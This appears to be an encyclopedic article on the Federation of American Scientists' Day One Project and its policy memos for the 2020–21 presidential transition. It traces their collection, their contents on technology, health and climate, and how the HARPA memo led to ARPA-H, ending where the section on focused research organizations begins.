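# The Day One Project's policy memos for the 2020–21 Biden transition

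## How the memos were gathered, written and delivered

The Day One Project is a programme of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy nonprofit in Washington. It helps people outside government turn ideas about science and technology into short proposals for federal action. The project initially aimed to have about 100 proposals ready for whoever became president on 20 January 2021, each developed enough for an agency or a White House office to start work on it. It published them as Day One memos, under their authors' names, during 2020 and the first months of 2021. This period included the transition, the eleven weeks between the November 2020 election and the inauguration, when the incoming team prepared to govern.

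Scientists and engineers who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in November 1945 to press for international control of atomic energy. In *Our History*, FAS credits itself with a part in creating the National Science Foundation and in the law that kept the nuclear arsenal under civilian control. It says it turned in 2018 towards "policy entrepreneurship", its term for giving experts and people with first-hand experience of a problem the means to change policy themselves.

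Daniel Correa founded the Day One Project the following year. He knew the offices that would receive the memos. According to *Dan Correa*, a profile by the Institute for Progress, a think tank on whose board he sits, he spent four years in the Obama administration, working on innovation policy as an assistant director in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House body that advises the president and coordinates agencies. He then ran a project at Stanford that recruited technical experts to write policy proposals, which in hindsight seems to have prepared him for the Day One Project.

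The memos were timed for the transition because a new government's policy staff then have a lot to write and can use finished text from outside. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Presidential Transition Guide 2020*, a handbook for campaigns, lists more than 4,000 appointments for a new president to make, over 1,200 of which need Senate confirmation, and more than 100 federal agencies to learn about. The next edition, the *2023 Presidential Transition Guide*, adds that in the same weeks the policy staff need to produce a platform built from campaign promises and a plan for the first 100 to 200 days, including draft executive actions, a budget proposal and possible legislation.

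Other outside groups have long written playbooks for incoming administrations, as Government Executive (2026) notes. The best-known recent one is Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation plan that Donald Trump drew on when he dismantled parts of the civil service. The Atlantic Council also chose to offer 100 ideas that same winter, but its *100 Ideas for the first 100 days* (2021) came out one idea at a time after the inauguration and had reached number 17 by 5 February. Correa planned to have the whole set ready before the inauguration and to get much of it by asking strangers.

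The Day One Project was founded in 2019, launched publicly in January 2020 and aimed to deliver its proposals in January 2021, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has published a conflicting date. The Day One Project's *Changing Policy from a Noun to a Verb* describes an idea from 2019 "to arm the next presidential administration in January 2020", and the same sentence appears on the main FAS site. No administration took office that month, so the year must be a mistake for 2021. In March 2024, Correa wrote for FAS that his original pitch was 100 ideas "we could deliver to the victor in January 2021". The National Academies' February 2020 notice, *The Day One Project ideas for the future of science and tech*, already had "2021 and beyond" in its full title. A newer FAS page, *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, mentions the 100 proposals but omits the handover date.

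### The open call, the accelerator and the workshops

The Day One Project launched in the second half of January 2020. Luminary Labs, whose chief executive attended the launch, published an account on 30 January. *Today's policy, tomorrow's reality* dates the launch to "last week" and describes the project's first steps. The project posted 15 starter ideas online, on energy, health, technology and other subjects, as examples of what it wanted. It also opened a short form that asked applicants what the problem was, why it mattered and what they would do about it. The deadline was 6 February, about two weeks after the launch.

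The June 2021 version of the Federation of American Scientists' *About the Day One Project* told applicants they "need not be an expert in policymaking" and had only to be passionate about a promising idea. The project planned to pick a cohort from the submissions for its accelerator, a 45-day programme in which contributors would develop their ideas into memos with help from people who had served in government. It also planned an event later in the year where the cohort could pitch to policymakers.

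The Federation of American Scientists' *First Accelerator* (2022) lists 14 participants in that first cohort, some of them policy veterans and others new to the work. Eight of their memos are dated between 21 July and 17 September 2020. The first, on infant nutrition, veterans' health care and trust in health data, appeared more than five months after the call closed. Later ones proposed a national climate bank, a plan against catastrophic wildfire, and the use of machine learning to sort grant applications, which that memo's author expected to save over $300 million a year. The accelerator continued after the election with a technology policy round that started in March 2021, in which more than 30 authors developed 18 ideas. Former participants quoted on the project's website describe nine weeks of work rather than six.

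A second stream of material came from people who had already held office. By its own count the project engaged over 250 "veteran policymakers" in workshops, first in person and then also online. The sessions dealt with one agency at a time, and the project lists nine:

- the National Science Foundation
- the National Institutes of Health
- the Federal Communications Commission
- the Departments of Energy, Education, Defense and Transportation
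- the Patent and Trademark Office
- the Agency for International Development

Participants spoke off the record so they could be candid about what had gone wrong in their time. Organizers wanted policy and governance ideas for the first days and months, lessons from past failures, and the technical posts each agency would struggle to fill. The interest in staffing led to a separate open call, which the project used to list the 150 federal roles where scientific expertise matters most.

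FAS describes its purpose as "democratizing" policymaking, a description that fits the open call better than the workshops, which gathered the views of former insiders. Still, combining the two made sense as a way to produce usable memos. An outsider may know a problem better than anyone in Washington but have no idea which office could act on it, and a former official can identify that office. The project's own staff, who worked between the two groups, included two technical editors in mid-2021, along with fellows who oversaw particular subjects. Colleen Chien, a law professor at Santa Clara, curated the collections on inclusive innovation and on evidence-based policymaking.

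Philanthropies paid for the work. In June 2021 the project listed eight "Partners", without giving amounts: Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Kavli Foundation, Schmidt Futures, the Ewing Marion Kauffman Foundation, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, the Lemelson Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Foundation and the Ford Foundation. InfluenceWatch, a watchdog wiki critical of the project's backers, counts more than 20 funders. It also reports that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was closely involved at the start, and that two of its senior people, Tom Kalil and Kumar Garg, spoke at the launch. InfluenceWatch mistakenly describes the whole project as an effort to fill science posts in the executive branch, which was the purpose of only its staffing list.

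### The parts of a memo

*Zero Emission Fueling Stations for Trucks and Buses* (Drake, 2020) follows the standard format. Dated November 2020, it runs to seven pages, including the cover material and the author's biography. It calls on the next administration to help build a national network of charging and hydrogen stations for commercial vehicles. John Drake directed supply-chain policy at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. He had earlier held senior posts in Obama's Department of Transportation and represented the trucking industry before the Senate.

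The memo opens with a one-paragraph summary that stands on its own. It states the goal and the federal role, and explains that work should begin on day one because it needs most of a four-year term to show results. The next section, "Challenge and Opportunity," makes the case for acting. Drake reports that between 1990 and 2018, greenhouse-gas emissions rose by 90.1% for commercial trucks and 158.8% for buses, compared with 21.6% for passenger cars. Cleaner vehicles exist, but operators will not buy them without somewhere to refuel, and in 2019 the country had 41 open retail hydrogen stations, most of them in California and the Northeast.

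Drake draws on his years in the industry to set out seven considerations before making his recommendations. Most truck and bus companies are small, with seven to ten vehicles and thin margins, and they keep a vehicle for a decade or more. Owners of highway travel plazas could oppose new stations that compete with them or support stations on their own premises, depending on how the government designs the incentives. Because federal rules limit driving hours, a slow recharge takes up time a driver could be paid for. Weight limits mean that a heavy battery reduces the freight a truck can carry. These two pages would show an official new to trucking where resistance was likely to come from.

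The "Plan of Action" sets out what the administration should do in its first 100 days. Drake wants it to prioritize legislation that would provide grants and tax credits, speed up the approval of sites, use an existing federal survey of truck parking to choose locations, and change title 23 of the United States Code so that states could spend gas-tax money on stations at truck stops. He asks the White House to coordinate the Departments of Transportation and Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. He also wants it to bring together manufacturers, fleets, ports, unions and truck-stop owners, and to start pilot projects on busy corridors.

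The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called its proposals "implementation-ready", a standard Drake's memo only partly meets. It names the statute, the agencies and the people to invite, but gives no cost and drafts no legislative language. His largest request depends on Congress, so an official who agreed with it would still have had to write a bill. Other authors proposed budgets. FAS's *Creating an Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA-L) for the Department of Labor*, published in March 2021, included a request for $100 million a year for five years.

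Drake's memo has two disclaimers. The cover carries the project's standard notice that the views are the author's own and not those of the Day One Project or its leadership council. At the back, Drake adds that he is not writing on behalf of the Chamber either. The standard notice let FAS publish proposals that conflicted with each other or that FAS itself would not have defended. The notice seems odd on the ARPA-L paper, which members of the project's own staff wrote with Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA.

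Authors had some freedom within the template. *Addressing Challenges at the Intersection of Civil Rights and Technology* (Moy and Rejouis, 2020) kept the summary, challenge and plan but ended with six questions a sceptical official might ask. Laura Moy taught law at Georgetown, and Gabrielle Rejouis worked for the racial-justice group Color Of Change. They proposed a task force inside OSTP, under the U.S. chief technology officer, to deal with discrimination by algorithms in housing, jobs and credit. They argued that civil-rights agencies lacked technical skill and technology agencies lacked civil-rights expertise, so staff should move between them on temporary assignments. One question was why the Justice Department should not lead. They answered that the chief technology officer was better placed to coordinate many agencies and that a White House lead would signal commitment. Another was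 whether technology companies should have a say. They came close to saying no, calling the companies' past responses "underwhelming at best".

The memos' pages on the FAS website are often much shorter than the full documents, so they understate how detailed the series was. The web version of the Moy and Rejouis paper, dated 18 December 2020, is a summary that takes about a minute to read, while the argument, the plan and the questions are in the seven-page document.

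The agency workshops led to a longer document for fewer readers, with advice useful mainly to the person about to run the agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transition Document for the United States Patent and Trademark Office* (2021) came out on 15 January 2021, five days before the inauguration. It contains more than 25 recommendations from a group of veteran policymakers and a cover memo on the office's main problems. IPWatchdog (2021), a patent-law news site, described the contents in detail. Many of the proposals concern the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the tribunal inside the office that can cancel a patent after a challenge. Stephen Yelderman of Notre Dame suggested that the next director weigh a patent's age, market value and litigation history when deciding whether to hear a challenge, and pointed out that the courts probably could not review that choice. Teresa Rea,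 a former acting director of the office, and Sharon Barner, a former deputy director, proposed a pilot in which the world's five largest patent offices would share examination work.

IPWatchdog complained that the document gave more detail on ideas favourable to patent challengers than on ideas favourable to owners. It attributed the document's positions to "the Day One Project" as a whole, although individual contributors had signed many of them. One commenter wondered whether the contributors knew that being named might make them seem to endorse other people's suggestions. Collective documents risk this confusion, which a single-author memo with a disclaimer on its cover avoids.

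### Getting the proposals to the government

The project's most prominent appeal before the election appeared on 22 September 2020. In Scientific American's *The Next Administration Must Get Science and Technology Policy Right*, nine signatories declared themselves united behind the project's ideas "on a nonpartisan basis" and asked the next president, whoever won, to make investment in science and technology a core priority. John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Susan Eisenhower, who had sat on an energy advisory board under George W. Bush, signed as co-chairs of the leadership council. The other seven were:

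- Wanda Austin, former chief executive of The Aerospace Corporation and a member of Obama's council of science advisers
- Ryan Costello, a former Republican congressman from Pennsylvania
- Margaret Hamburg, a former commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration
- Eric Lander, president of the Broad Institute and former co-chair of Obama's council of science advisers
- Arati Prabhakar, by then head of the nonprofit Actuate
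- Kathy Sullivan, a former astronaut who led the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration
- Deborah Wince-Smith, a technology official under Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush

The article recommends no particular memo. Its value to the project came from the names. Within four months, the president-elect had chosen one of the people named, Lander, as his science adviser.

After the election, the press and the authors' employers also publicized the memos. On 23 November 2020, Axios' *Biden's openings for tech progress* cited a Day One paper by Amina Fazlullah. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, promoted a brief in which the director of its policy lab, Brandie Nonnecke, urged the Biden administration to protect outside researchers' access to social-media data. The project also ran online conversations in which an author presented an idea to a veteran policymaker.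 When the technology accelerator closed in 2021, Quentin Palfrey, then acting general counsel of the Commerce Department, spoke at its showcase, so at least one serving official heard authors directly.

The clearest case of the project putting its proposals before the White House was its reply to a letter that President-elect Biden wrote to Lander on 15 January 2021. The letter, modelled on one that Franklin Roosevelt sent his science adviser in 1944, asked five questions about the future of American science. As Axios' *Biden seeks to "refresh" America's grand science strategy* summarized them, they covered the lessons of the pandemic, climate change, competition with China, the sharing of science's benefits among all Americans, and the long-term health of research. Biden (2021), in *A Letter to Dr. Eric S. Lander*, also asked Lander to consult scientific leaders and the wider public, and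 the project took this as an invitation. It replied in the last week of February, according to Aftergood (2021) in *Science in the Public Interest*, a post on the FAS site. The reply matched proposals to the president's questions. For the pandemic question, the project suggested open-source drug development and a health research agency modelled on DARPA, which a Day One memo had already proposed. Aftergood does not mention any response from Lander's office.

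By then many of the memos referred to the incoming administration by name. Evasius (2020), in *A Convergence Directorate at the National Science Foundation*, addressed "the Biden-Harris Administration" on 9 December, and Cassidy (2020) did the same two weeks later in *Streamlining the Patent Application Process to Nurture the Innovation of Tomorrow*. But Moy and Rejouis still wrote of "the next administration" between those dates, and so did several authors in the first week of January.

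That wording barely weakens the project's claim to be nonpartisan, because Correa had always meant to deliver the memos to whoever won, and by December the winner was known. The proposals are a better test of the claim, and they differ. Moy and Rejouis wanted the new task force to build on work from the Obama White House and regretted that little had happened in the four years since, which a re-elected Trump would hardly have welcomed. Cassidy's request for clearer and more concise patent applications doesn't obviously favor either party. In the patent office document, Mark Cohen, a China specialist at Berkeley, reported broad agreement that relations with China should not go back to their "pre-2017 form", which meant keeping part of what Trump had changed.

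## How many memos there were and what they proposed

The Day One Project published about 93 memos before the inauguration on 20 January 2021, close to the 100 it had aimed for, and about 32 more by the end of April. Both figures are approximate counts from the Federation of American Scientists' online *Publication Archive*, which visitors can filter to show only the project's memos.

### Counting the memos

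The filtered archive shows 12 memos a page, newest first. In the copies stored on 10 November 2026, page 35 has nine memos dated before the inauguration and three after, and page 42 goes back to April 2020. If pages 36 to 42 are all full, they hold 84 memos, and the nine on page 35 bring the total to 93.

| Archive page | Dates of the memos | Memos before the inauguration | Titles known |
|---|---|---|---|
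| 35 | 12–22 January 2021 | 9 | 9 |
| 36 | 21 December 2020–11 January 2021 | 12 | 12 |
| 37 | December 2020 | 12 | 12 |
| 38 | 17 November–4 December 2020 | 12 | 12 |
| 39 | 25 October to mid-November 2020 | 12 | 9 |
| 40 | Roughly October 2020 | 12 | 12 |
| 41 | 21 July–30 September 2020 | 12 | 12 |
| 42 | 19 April–21 July 2020 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | | 93 | 90 |

The memo titles on pages 37, 39 and 40 of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) archive have to be pieced together from other listings. FAS also prints the memos' summaries in the same order as the archive, and these supply every title for pages 37 and 40 and eight of the twelve for page 39. An unfiltered version of the archive, which mixes memos with blog posts, supplies a ninth. The three titles still missing date from mid-November.

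The number could be slightly higher, because there may be a page 43 with older memos. Ten of the memos on page 42 are dated between 19 and 26 April 2020 and look like a batch upload. If these ten came from the 15 starter ideas posted at the launch, the other five might be on the next page, for a total of 98.

Some of the archive's dates are wrong. The memo proposing a health research agency, HARPA, is dated 23 January 2020 on its cover, but the archive lists it under 19 April. The archive dates Heston and Toner's memo on privacy and AI, *Have Your Data and Use It Too* (2020), to 26 April 2020, yet its summary addresses "the Biden-Harris Administration", and Biden did not choose Kamala Harris as his running mate until August. The Benton Institute (2020) listed the memo in a daily digest of communications policy on 10 November. Either FAS rewrote an older text after the election or the archive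 date is wrong. Neither discrepancy changes the count, since all the dates fall before the inauguration, but a similar error in mid-January could put a memo on the wrong side of it. FAS may also have added or removed entries since then. One entry can contain many proposals, and the patent office document, which makes 25 or more recommendations, counts once.

The project appears to have published 32 memos after the inauguration, bringing the total for the whole period to about 125. Three are on page 35, followed by a full page of 12 dated 26 January to 16 February 2021. The next page should hold another 12, of which 11 titles are known, and five more date from 12 to 28 April. The project therefore kept publishing at much the same rate under the new government, although it had originally planned to hand over a finished set.

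### What the proposals asked for

The Federation of American Scientists' subject tags are a poor guide to what the memos are about. On its page for July to September 2020, seven of the twelve memos are under "Climate & Environment", including memos on infant nutrition, veterans' health care and the sharing of research data. A memo on recruiting teachers of color is under "Emerging Technology", and one on the search for life on other planets is under "Global Risk". Judging by their titles and summaries, about 20 of the 90 known memos are mainly about digital technology, including AI, and about 15 are mainly about health. Only eight are mainly about climate, energy or natural disasters.

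Several of the technology memos concerned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees broadband. The Federation of American Scientists' *Increasing Public Engagement and Transparency at the FCC* called for a second public meeting each month, where staff would present the decisions likely to come up for a vote in the next several months. Another memo asked the FCC to reclassify broadband as a "telecommunications service", which would put the agency on firmer legal ground to restore the 2015 net neutrality rules. Those rules had barred providers from blocking or discriminating against internet traffic. A memo on the "homework gap" estimated that 16 million students lacked an adequate connection or device at home. It proposed letting schools use E-rate, an existing federal subsidy for their internet service, to pay for students' home subscriptions.

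The project published conflicting proposals on Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. An October 2020 memo proposed keeping the law but narrowing it. Platforms would have to obey court orders to remove illegal content, and Congress would update criminal law to cover online voter suppression and incitement to riot. In March 2021 the project published the Federation of American Scientists' *Section 230 Is Essential to the Internet's Future*, which opposed any weakening of the law. It attributed the harm done by large technology companies to a lack of competition and recommended action on antitrust, privacy and interoperability.

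The privacy memos also had competing aims. One called for a task force to eliminate click-through cookie notices on websites, and another for tougher enforcement of children's privacy law. But a third warned that platforms were interpreting privacy laws too cautiously and shutting out researchers who study human rights abuses and foreign propaganda. A fourth called for ensuring that privacy laws did not keep defendants from digital evidence that might help them in court. An official who took up all four would have had to decide who should have access to data.

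Some memos proposed changing how the government funds research, with ideas including HARPA and focused research organizations (FROs), startup-like nonprofit teams that would each build one scientific tool or dataset. Others worked through existing agencies. One memo proposed a new directorate at the National Science Foundation for research that crosses disciplines. Another would have required scientists with federal grants to share their data, and a third would have paid for research on the problems of state and local government. Another memo was a blueprint for putting total federal research spending on a new growth path.

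Among the climate memos, the National Climate Bank had the largest promised return. Its supporters expected $35 billion of federal money to produce $500 billion of investment within five years and create 5.4 million jobs. They wanted the bank to be a nonprofit outside the government, because Connecticut had taken money back from its own green bank to balance the state budget. The evidence in the memo supports only part of the forecast. State and local green banks had attracted $2.60 of private money for each dollar they put in. At that rate, $35 billion would bring in $91 billion, for a total of $126 billion. The rest would have to come from relending repaid money and from the bank's own borrowing, and a new bank would struggle to do much of either in five years.

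Another climate memo, on Earth observation, proposed that NASA double the share of its budget spent on studying the Earth, then 7%, within a year by moving existing money. It also called for $5 billion over five years for climate data research. An author writing on disasters wrote that federal aid gives counties little reason to prevent damage, because those that suffer more of it receive more money. After the inauguration, the project added proposals for a carbon tax that would return money to low-income households and for reviving the Energy Department's loan office.

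The health memos often refer to the pandemic, though many deal with older problems. According to the memo on open-source drug research, about 95% of human diseases have no approved treatment, because most are rare or mainly affect poor people and so offer companies little profit. The memo asked for $100 million in the first year and $200 million in the second to develop open-source medicines, starting with new uses for off-patent drugs. Another memo proposed trials to find better doses of expensive medicines, especially cancer drugs, and forecast savings of tens of billions of dollars a year. A third suggested using the infrastructure of agencies such as the Postal Service to set up telehealth hubs for rural veterans, 45% of whom lacked reliable broadband or suitable devices.

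Two memos dealt with false information about COVID-19. One proposed an office in the Department of Health and Human Services to track misinformation as it spread and work with social media companies to remove it. The other proposed a commission, like the one that investigated the September 11 attacks, to study afterwards what the public had been told and how it had affected the response. A memo on preventing the next pandemic reported that no agency assessed most wildlife imports for disease, and it called for a law to let the Department of Agriculture screen animals before they arrived.

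The Federation of American Scientists' *The Digital Corps* was among the most practical of the memos on education and work. It reported that fewer than 1% of the 8,000 technology staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs were under 30, and proposed a two-year government fellowship for recent graduates, with 20 to 50 in the first group. The memo named two agencies that could run the programme and allowed 12 months to recruit, train and place people. Another proposal would have paid college students and recent graduates to tutor schoolchildren online, to address both lost learning and youth unemployment. A plan to develop skilled workers called for computer science lessons from preschool to the end of high school.

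The project made little effort to reconcile its authors' budgets, as its memos on manufacturing and regional growth show. On 26 October 2020, according to the archive, it published two plans to help companies bring new technologies to market. They covered almost identical industries, including robotics, synthetic biology and advanced semiconductors. One proposed spending $50 billion a year for five years through a new office in the Commerce Department. The other proposed a single $500 million fund to match private investment. In total, the first proposal was 500 times as large as the second, and nothing in their summaries would help an official choose between them.

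Other memos in this group focused more on where growth took place. One proposed 1,000 small-business incubators at historically Black colleges and at land-grant universities, public institutions originally endowed with federal land. Another proposed "innovation zones" with laboratories, training and investors in the same neighbourhood. Shortages of masks and other medical equipment led to separate proposals for a manufacturing reserve that the government could activate in an emergency and for a national collaborative to make protective equipment.

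### Artificial intelligence

Seven of the 90 known memos were mainly about AI, and Moy and Rejouis's paper on discrimination by algorithms could count as an eighth. They mostly proposed that the government fund AI, use it in its own work or stop others from misusing it.

The largest funding request was in a memo on public-private research partnerships, which proposed ten national AI institutes. Each would run for ten years on $10 million a year from industry and government together, for a total cost of $1 billion. A memo published eight days later argued that basic and defence research would not be enough to keep the country ahead of China. It proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, fund AI projects for hospitals, city governments and social services. An AI researcher would lead each project jointly with someone from the organization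 that would run the finished system, giving that organization a say in the design.

Heston and Toner recommended that the United States lead the world in privacy-preserving machine learning, a set of techniques for learning from data while exposing less of it. They argued that growth depended on privacy. By one estimate they cited, AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but Americans feared what companies and agencies would do with their data.

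Two authors wanted agencies to use AI themselves, one to sort grant applications and one to protect the integrity of government payments. Another memo from the same month proposed openness about the automated systems agencies use to make decisions. The payments memo and the openness memo came out ten days apart and would have made sense as one policy, because an agency that uses software to flag improper payments should be able to explain the result to the person whose payment it stopped.

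Fleischmann and Greenberg (2021) made the most far-reaching proposal, for an independent regulatory agency, in *A Fair Artificial Intelligence Research & Regulation (FAIRR) Bureau*. They argued that technology companies were already making policy through their choices about data and the biases in their algorithms. They warned that the country risked becoming a "technocracy" if the government left those choices to the companies. Moy and Rejouis had proposed a White House task force for some of the same problems, which a president could set up far more quickly but which would have had no regulatory powers of its own.

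The memos covered bias, loss of privacy, unexplained decisions by government software, corporate power and competition with China. The proposal for a labor research agency, ARPA-L, also covered job losses from automation. None of the known titles or summaries deals with AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, people losing control of very capable systems, or the use of AI to develop weapons. Fleischmann and Greenberg came closest. They wrote that AI could cause deaths as well as save lives, and that national security was among the things at stake. In February 2021 the project published one more AI memo, *A National AI for Good Initiative*, about a shortage of good public data for social and scientific uses.

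### The policy instruments the authors chose

At least 12 of the 90 known memos proposed a task force, on subjects as varied as connected vehicles, regenerative farming, digital competition, telehealth and mining on the Moon. Task forces suit transition memos because a president can create one without Congress and at little cost, and because it makes someone responsible for an issue that falls between agencies. But a task force can usually only coordinate and recommend. The wildlife memo addressed this limit by also proposing a bill.

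Executive orders let a president act just as quickly and can bind agencies. The memo on lead paint and other housing hazards was a draft order to create a cabinet-level task force under the housing secretary. It came closer than most to FAS's promise of "implementation-ready" proposals, since White House lawyers would have had a text to edit. The disaster memo also proposed starting with an order and changing disaster law later. A memo on unemployment proposed that the president immediately sign two orders, one to boost state unemployment insurance and one to set up a commission on the future of work. The president could have set up the commission without Congress, but a lasting increase in benefits would have needed money from Congress.

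The most demanding proposals were for new offices and agencies. Besides the FAIRR Bureau and the Commerce Department office, memos proposed a misinformation office in the health department, a bioeconomy office in the White House and an astrobiology office at NASA. Some of these could have begun as reorganizations, but others, especially an independent regulator or an office spending $50 billion a year, needed congressional action from the start.

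The HARPA and ARPA-L proposals followed the ARPA model, in which programme managers choose and fund risky projects for a limited time. The ARPA-L memo proposed an agency inside the Department of Labor that would run independently, under a director confirmed by the Senate and a deputy from the career civil service. It would contract out all its research to companies, universities and nonprofits, which would test things like faster job training and personalized information about local vacancies. The memo did not explain in detail who would buy the results. DARPA can count on the armed forces as a customer, whereas ARPA-L would have had to persuade employers, community colleges and states to adopt whatever worked.

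Several memos also proposed fellowships or "corps". The Earth observation memo proposed a Climate Corps to place science graduates in towns facing floods and fires, and another memo proposed putting makers in residence at federal agencies. The entrepreneurial fellowship was for scientists and engineers who wanted to turn a discovery into a product. Programmes like these can start small, as the Digital Corps was meant to, and grow if the first group does well.

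Relatively few memos relied only on existing powers and organizations. The FCC proposals did, and so did a memo proposing that the Department of Education revise its grant rules so that states could spend federal money on evaluating their programmes. According to the memo, these changes needed no legislation, although it recommended a task force to draft them.

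## Two proposals that became institutions

FAS credits its memos with inspiring $2.6 billion in investment, and it cites two of them more than any others. One proposed a health research agency modelled on DARPA, and the other proposed focused research organizations (FROs); both now exist. A campaign and a presidential candidate already backed the health agency when its memo appeared. Private donors were the first to back FROs, and a large federal programme followed five years later.

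### HARPA and ARPA-H

Michael Stebbins and Geoffrey Ling, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists memo *Creating the Health Advanced Research Projects Agency (HARPA)*, both knew how the government funds research. Stebbins had spent six years as assistant director for biotechnology in OSTP, the White House science office. Ling, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins, had directed DARPA's Biological Technologies Office. They began with the shortage of treatments that the open-source drug memo also described. They wrote that for most untreated diseases, nobody was trying to develop a treatment.

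They blamed this on gaps between the two main sources of research money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), with a budget of $41 billion a year, mostly gives grants to academics, who have reason to pursue small, publishable advances. Companies pass over diseases whose treatments would earn little profit. A promising discovery can therefore stall because it needs more development than a grant will cover and is too risky for investors. HARPA would pay for that development. It would also fund tools with many uses, such as a test that measures every protein in a drop of blood, or a scanner cheaper and more portable than today's MRI machines.

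Stebbins and Ling modelled the agency on DARPA. By their account, DARPA has about 220 government employees, around 100 of them programme managers who oversee some 250 projects with about $3 billion a year. The managers stay for three to five years. They can fund universities, companies or public laboratories, and often back several approaches to the same goal because they expect some to fail. Their contracts set milestones and "go/no-go" decision points, so a manager can end a project that isn't working. Stebbins and Ling wrote that ordinary federal research grants are almost never ended this way.

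The HARPA proposal called for an agency that would report directly to the health secretary or an assistant secretary, with a chain of command separate from NIH. Its budget would be at least $100 million in the first year and $300 million in the second, eventually rising to several billion a year. Under the proposal, the president could either order a blueprint and then ask Congress for a law, or put the money in his annual budget, since an appropriation alone would be enough to set the agency up. The proposal also recommended three more agencies of the same kind, for agriculture, the environment and transportation.

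The Federation of American Scientists has overstated the memo's originality. In *Day One Project Contributor Dr. Geoffrey Ling Will Testify Before Congress*, its February 2022 announcement of Ling's appearance before a House committee, it wrote that he had "first called for" the agency in the memo two years earlier. But he had publicly called for it by 2017, when Axios' *The pitch for a health DARPA* described him and Bob Wright, a former chief executive of NBC, promoting an "Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, or HARPA". Wright said they had already been to the White House and Congress.

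The 2017 proposal had the main features of the later memo, including milestones, deadlines and independence from NIH. Ling called a separate chain of command "absolutely crucial" and estimated that the agency would need $2 billion to $3 billion. David Walt, a Harvard scientist who had chaired a DARPA advisory council, thought the model could help but warned that heavy regulation in health care makes it harder to get a new treatment to its users than a new military device.

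Wright worked through the Suzanne Wright Foundation, which had two employees and gave away about $400,000 a year. It promoted the idea with articles, a website and short videos that few people watched. The idea still reached the Biden campaign, and Biden was promoting it in a speech by August 2019. The memo came more than five months later, so it cannot be how he first heard of the idea. It is dated around the project's launch, so it did not come from the open call or the accelerator either. The memo contributed a detailed public version of a proposal that its authors and others were already promoting.

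The campaign also continued without the project. In April 2021 Solve M.E. (2021), a patient group for chronic fatigue syndrome, published a coalition letter asking President Biden to create HARPA. That month Biden requested $6.5 billion for the agency, by then called ARPA-H. He took the memo's second route, a budget request, but he wanted the agency inside NIH, as Bloomberg Law's *More Vaccines in ‘Record Time’ Seen for $6.5 Billion Medical Lab* (2021) reported. In June his staff argued for it in the White House's *Advanced Research Project Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2021), citing the COVID-19 vaccines, developed and approved in eleven months, as a sign of how fast medicine could move.

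Ling attached the memo to his February 2022 testimony to the House committee considering the agency. Congress created ARPA-H the following month in the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2022, and gave it $1 billion to start. In May the health secretary, Xavier Becerra, formally established it as an independent entity within NIH. He did so "ignoring congressional sentiment", according to *Steps taken to move US advanced research agency from concept to reality* (Serebrov, 2022).

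| | HARPA memo | ARPA-H |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Under the health secretary or an assistant secretary, separate from NIH | Independent entity within NIH |
| Starting budget | At least $100 million | $1 billion |
| Later budget | $300 million in the second year, eventually several billion a year | $1.5 billion a year |
| Who runs the research programmes | Programme managers on terms of about three to five years | Programme managers |
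| How it pays for research | Contracts with milestones and a right to cancel | Milestone-based funding through flexible agreements |
| Initial priorities | Neglected diseases and widely useful technologies | Cancer and hard problems with little commercial appeal |

ARPA-H is close enough to the memo's proposal to count as an adoption of it. Its first budget was ten times what Stebbins and Ling had requested, though its current budget is half the $3 billion they cited for DARPA. The main departure from the memo was placing it within NIH. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposal would have moved it to a new office elsewhere in the health department, closer to where the memo had proposed putting it. The American Association of Immunologists objected that the move could threaten the agency's independence, which Ling had wanted to protect by keeping it out of NIH.

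The agency has since lost programmes and staff. In August 2025 the government ended three programmes, on hospital cybersecurity, AI for medical imaging and preventive care. Anonymous sources told Politico that the cancelled research was worth about $150 million, according to BioSpace's *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head*. A House subcommittee then proposed cutting the 2026 budget from $1.5 billion to $945 million, but Congress kept it at $1.5 billion in a package that Trump signed on 3 February 2026. ARPA-H laid off at least 15 employees that week.

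*ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes the agency's shift under Trump towards chronic disease and the use of AI to speed up treatments. Some of that work could still help people whom the market neglects. But common chronic diseases already attract companies, so the shift weakens the agency's link to the memo's argument.

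ARPA-H is still starting projects. Research!America's *ARPA-H Health Innovation Projects and Initiatives* (2026) lists a March 2026 programme to develop a single, low-cost form of radiotherapy for cancers whether or not they have spread, including those that resist treatment. It also lists a programme launched in April to measure microplastics in the body and find safe ways to remove them.

The White House again requested $945 million for 2027, a cut of 37%. Robles (2026) reported in *Baldwin* that Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat, called the proposal "dead on arrival". In June a House subcommittee approved a bill that would keep the budget at $1.5 billion, according to AAMC's *House Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 HHS Spending Bill*. As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled the year's spending and faced a funding deadline of 11 December.

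### Focused research organizations

The second memo dealt with research tools that need a large, coordinated team but would not make money quickly. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) argued that neither universities nor companies were well suited to building them. Universities reward individual credit, which discourages researchers from spending years on a shared tool. Companies are good at teamwork but have little reason to give the results away.

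DARPA and similar agencies organize large projects by paying outside laboratories and companies, which keep their own incentives. A focused research organization (FRO) would instead employ the whole team, under its own chief executive, for a limited time. Possible subjects included brain mapping, new antibiotics and data for preventive medicine.

FAS has a stronger claim to the first full proposal for this idea than for HARPA. Sam Rodriques and Adam Marblestone had developed the idea at MIT in a group that included Andrew Payne, according to MIT Media Lab's *Former MIT researchers advance a new model for innovation*. Correa, the project's founder, calls their memo the "initial blueprint".

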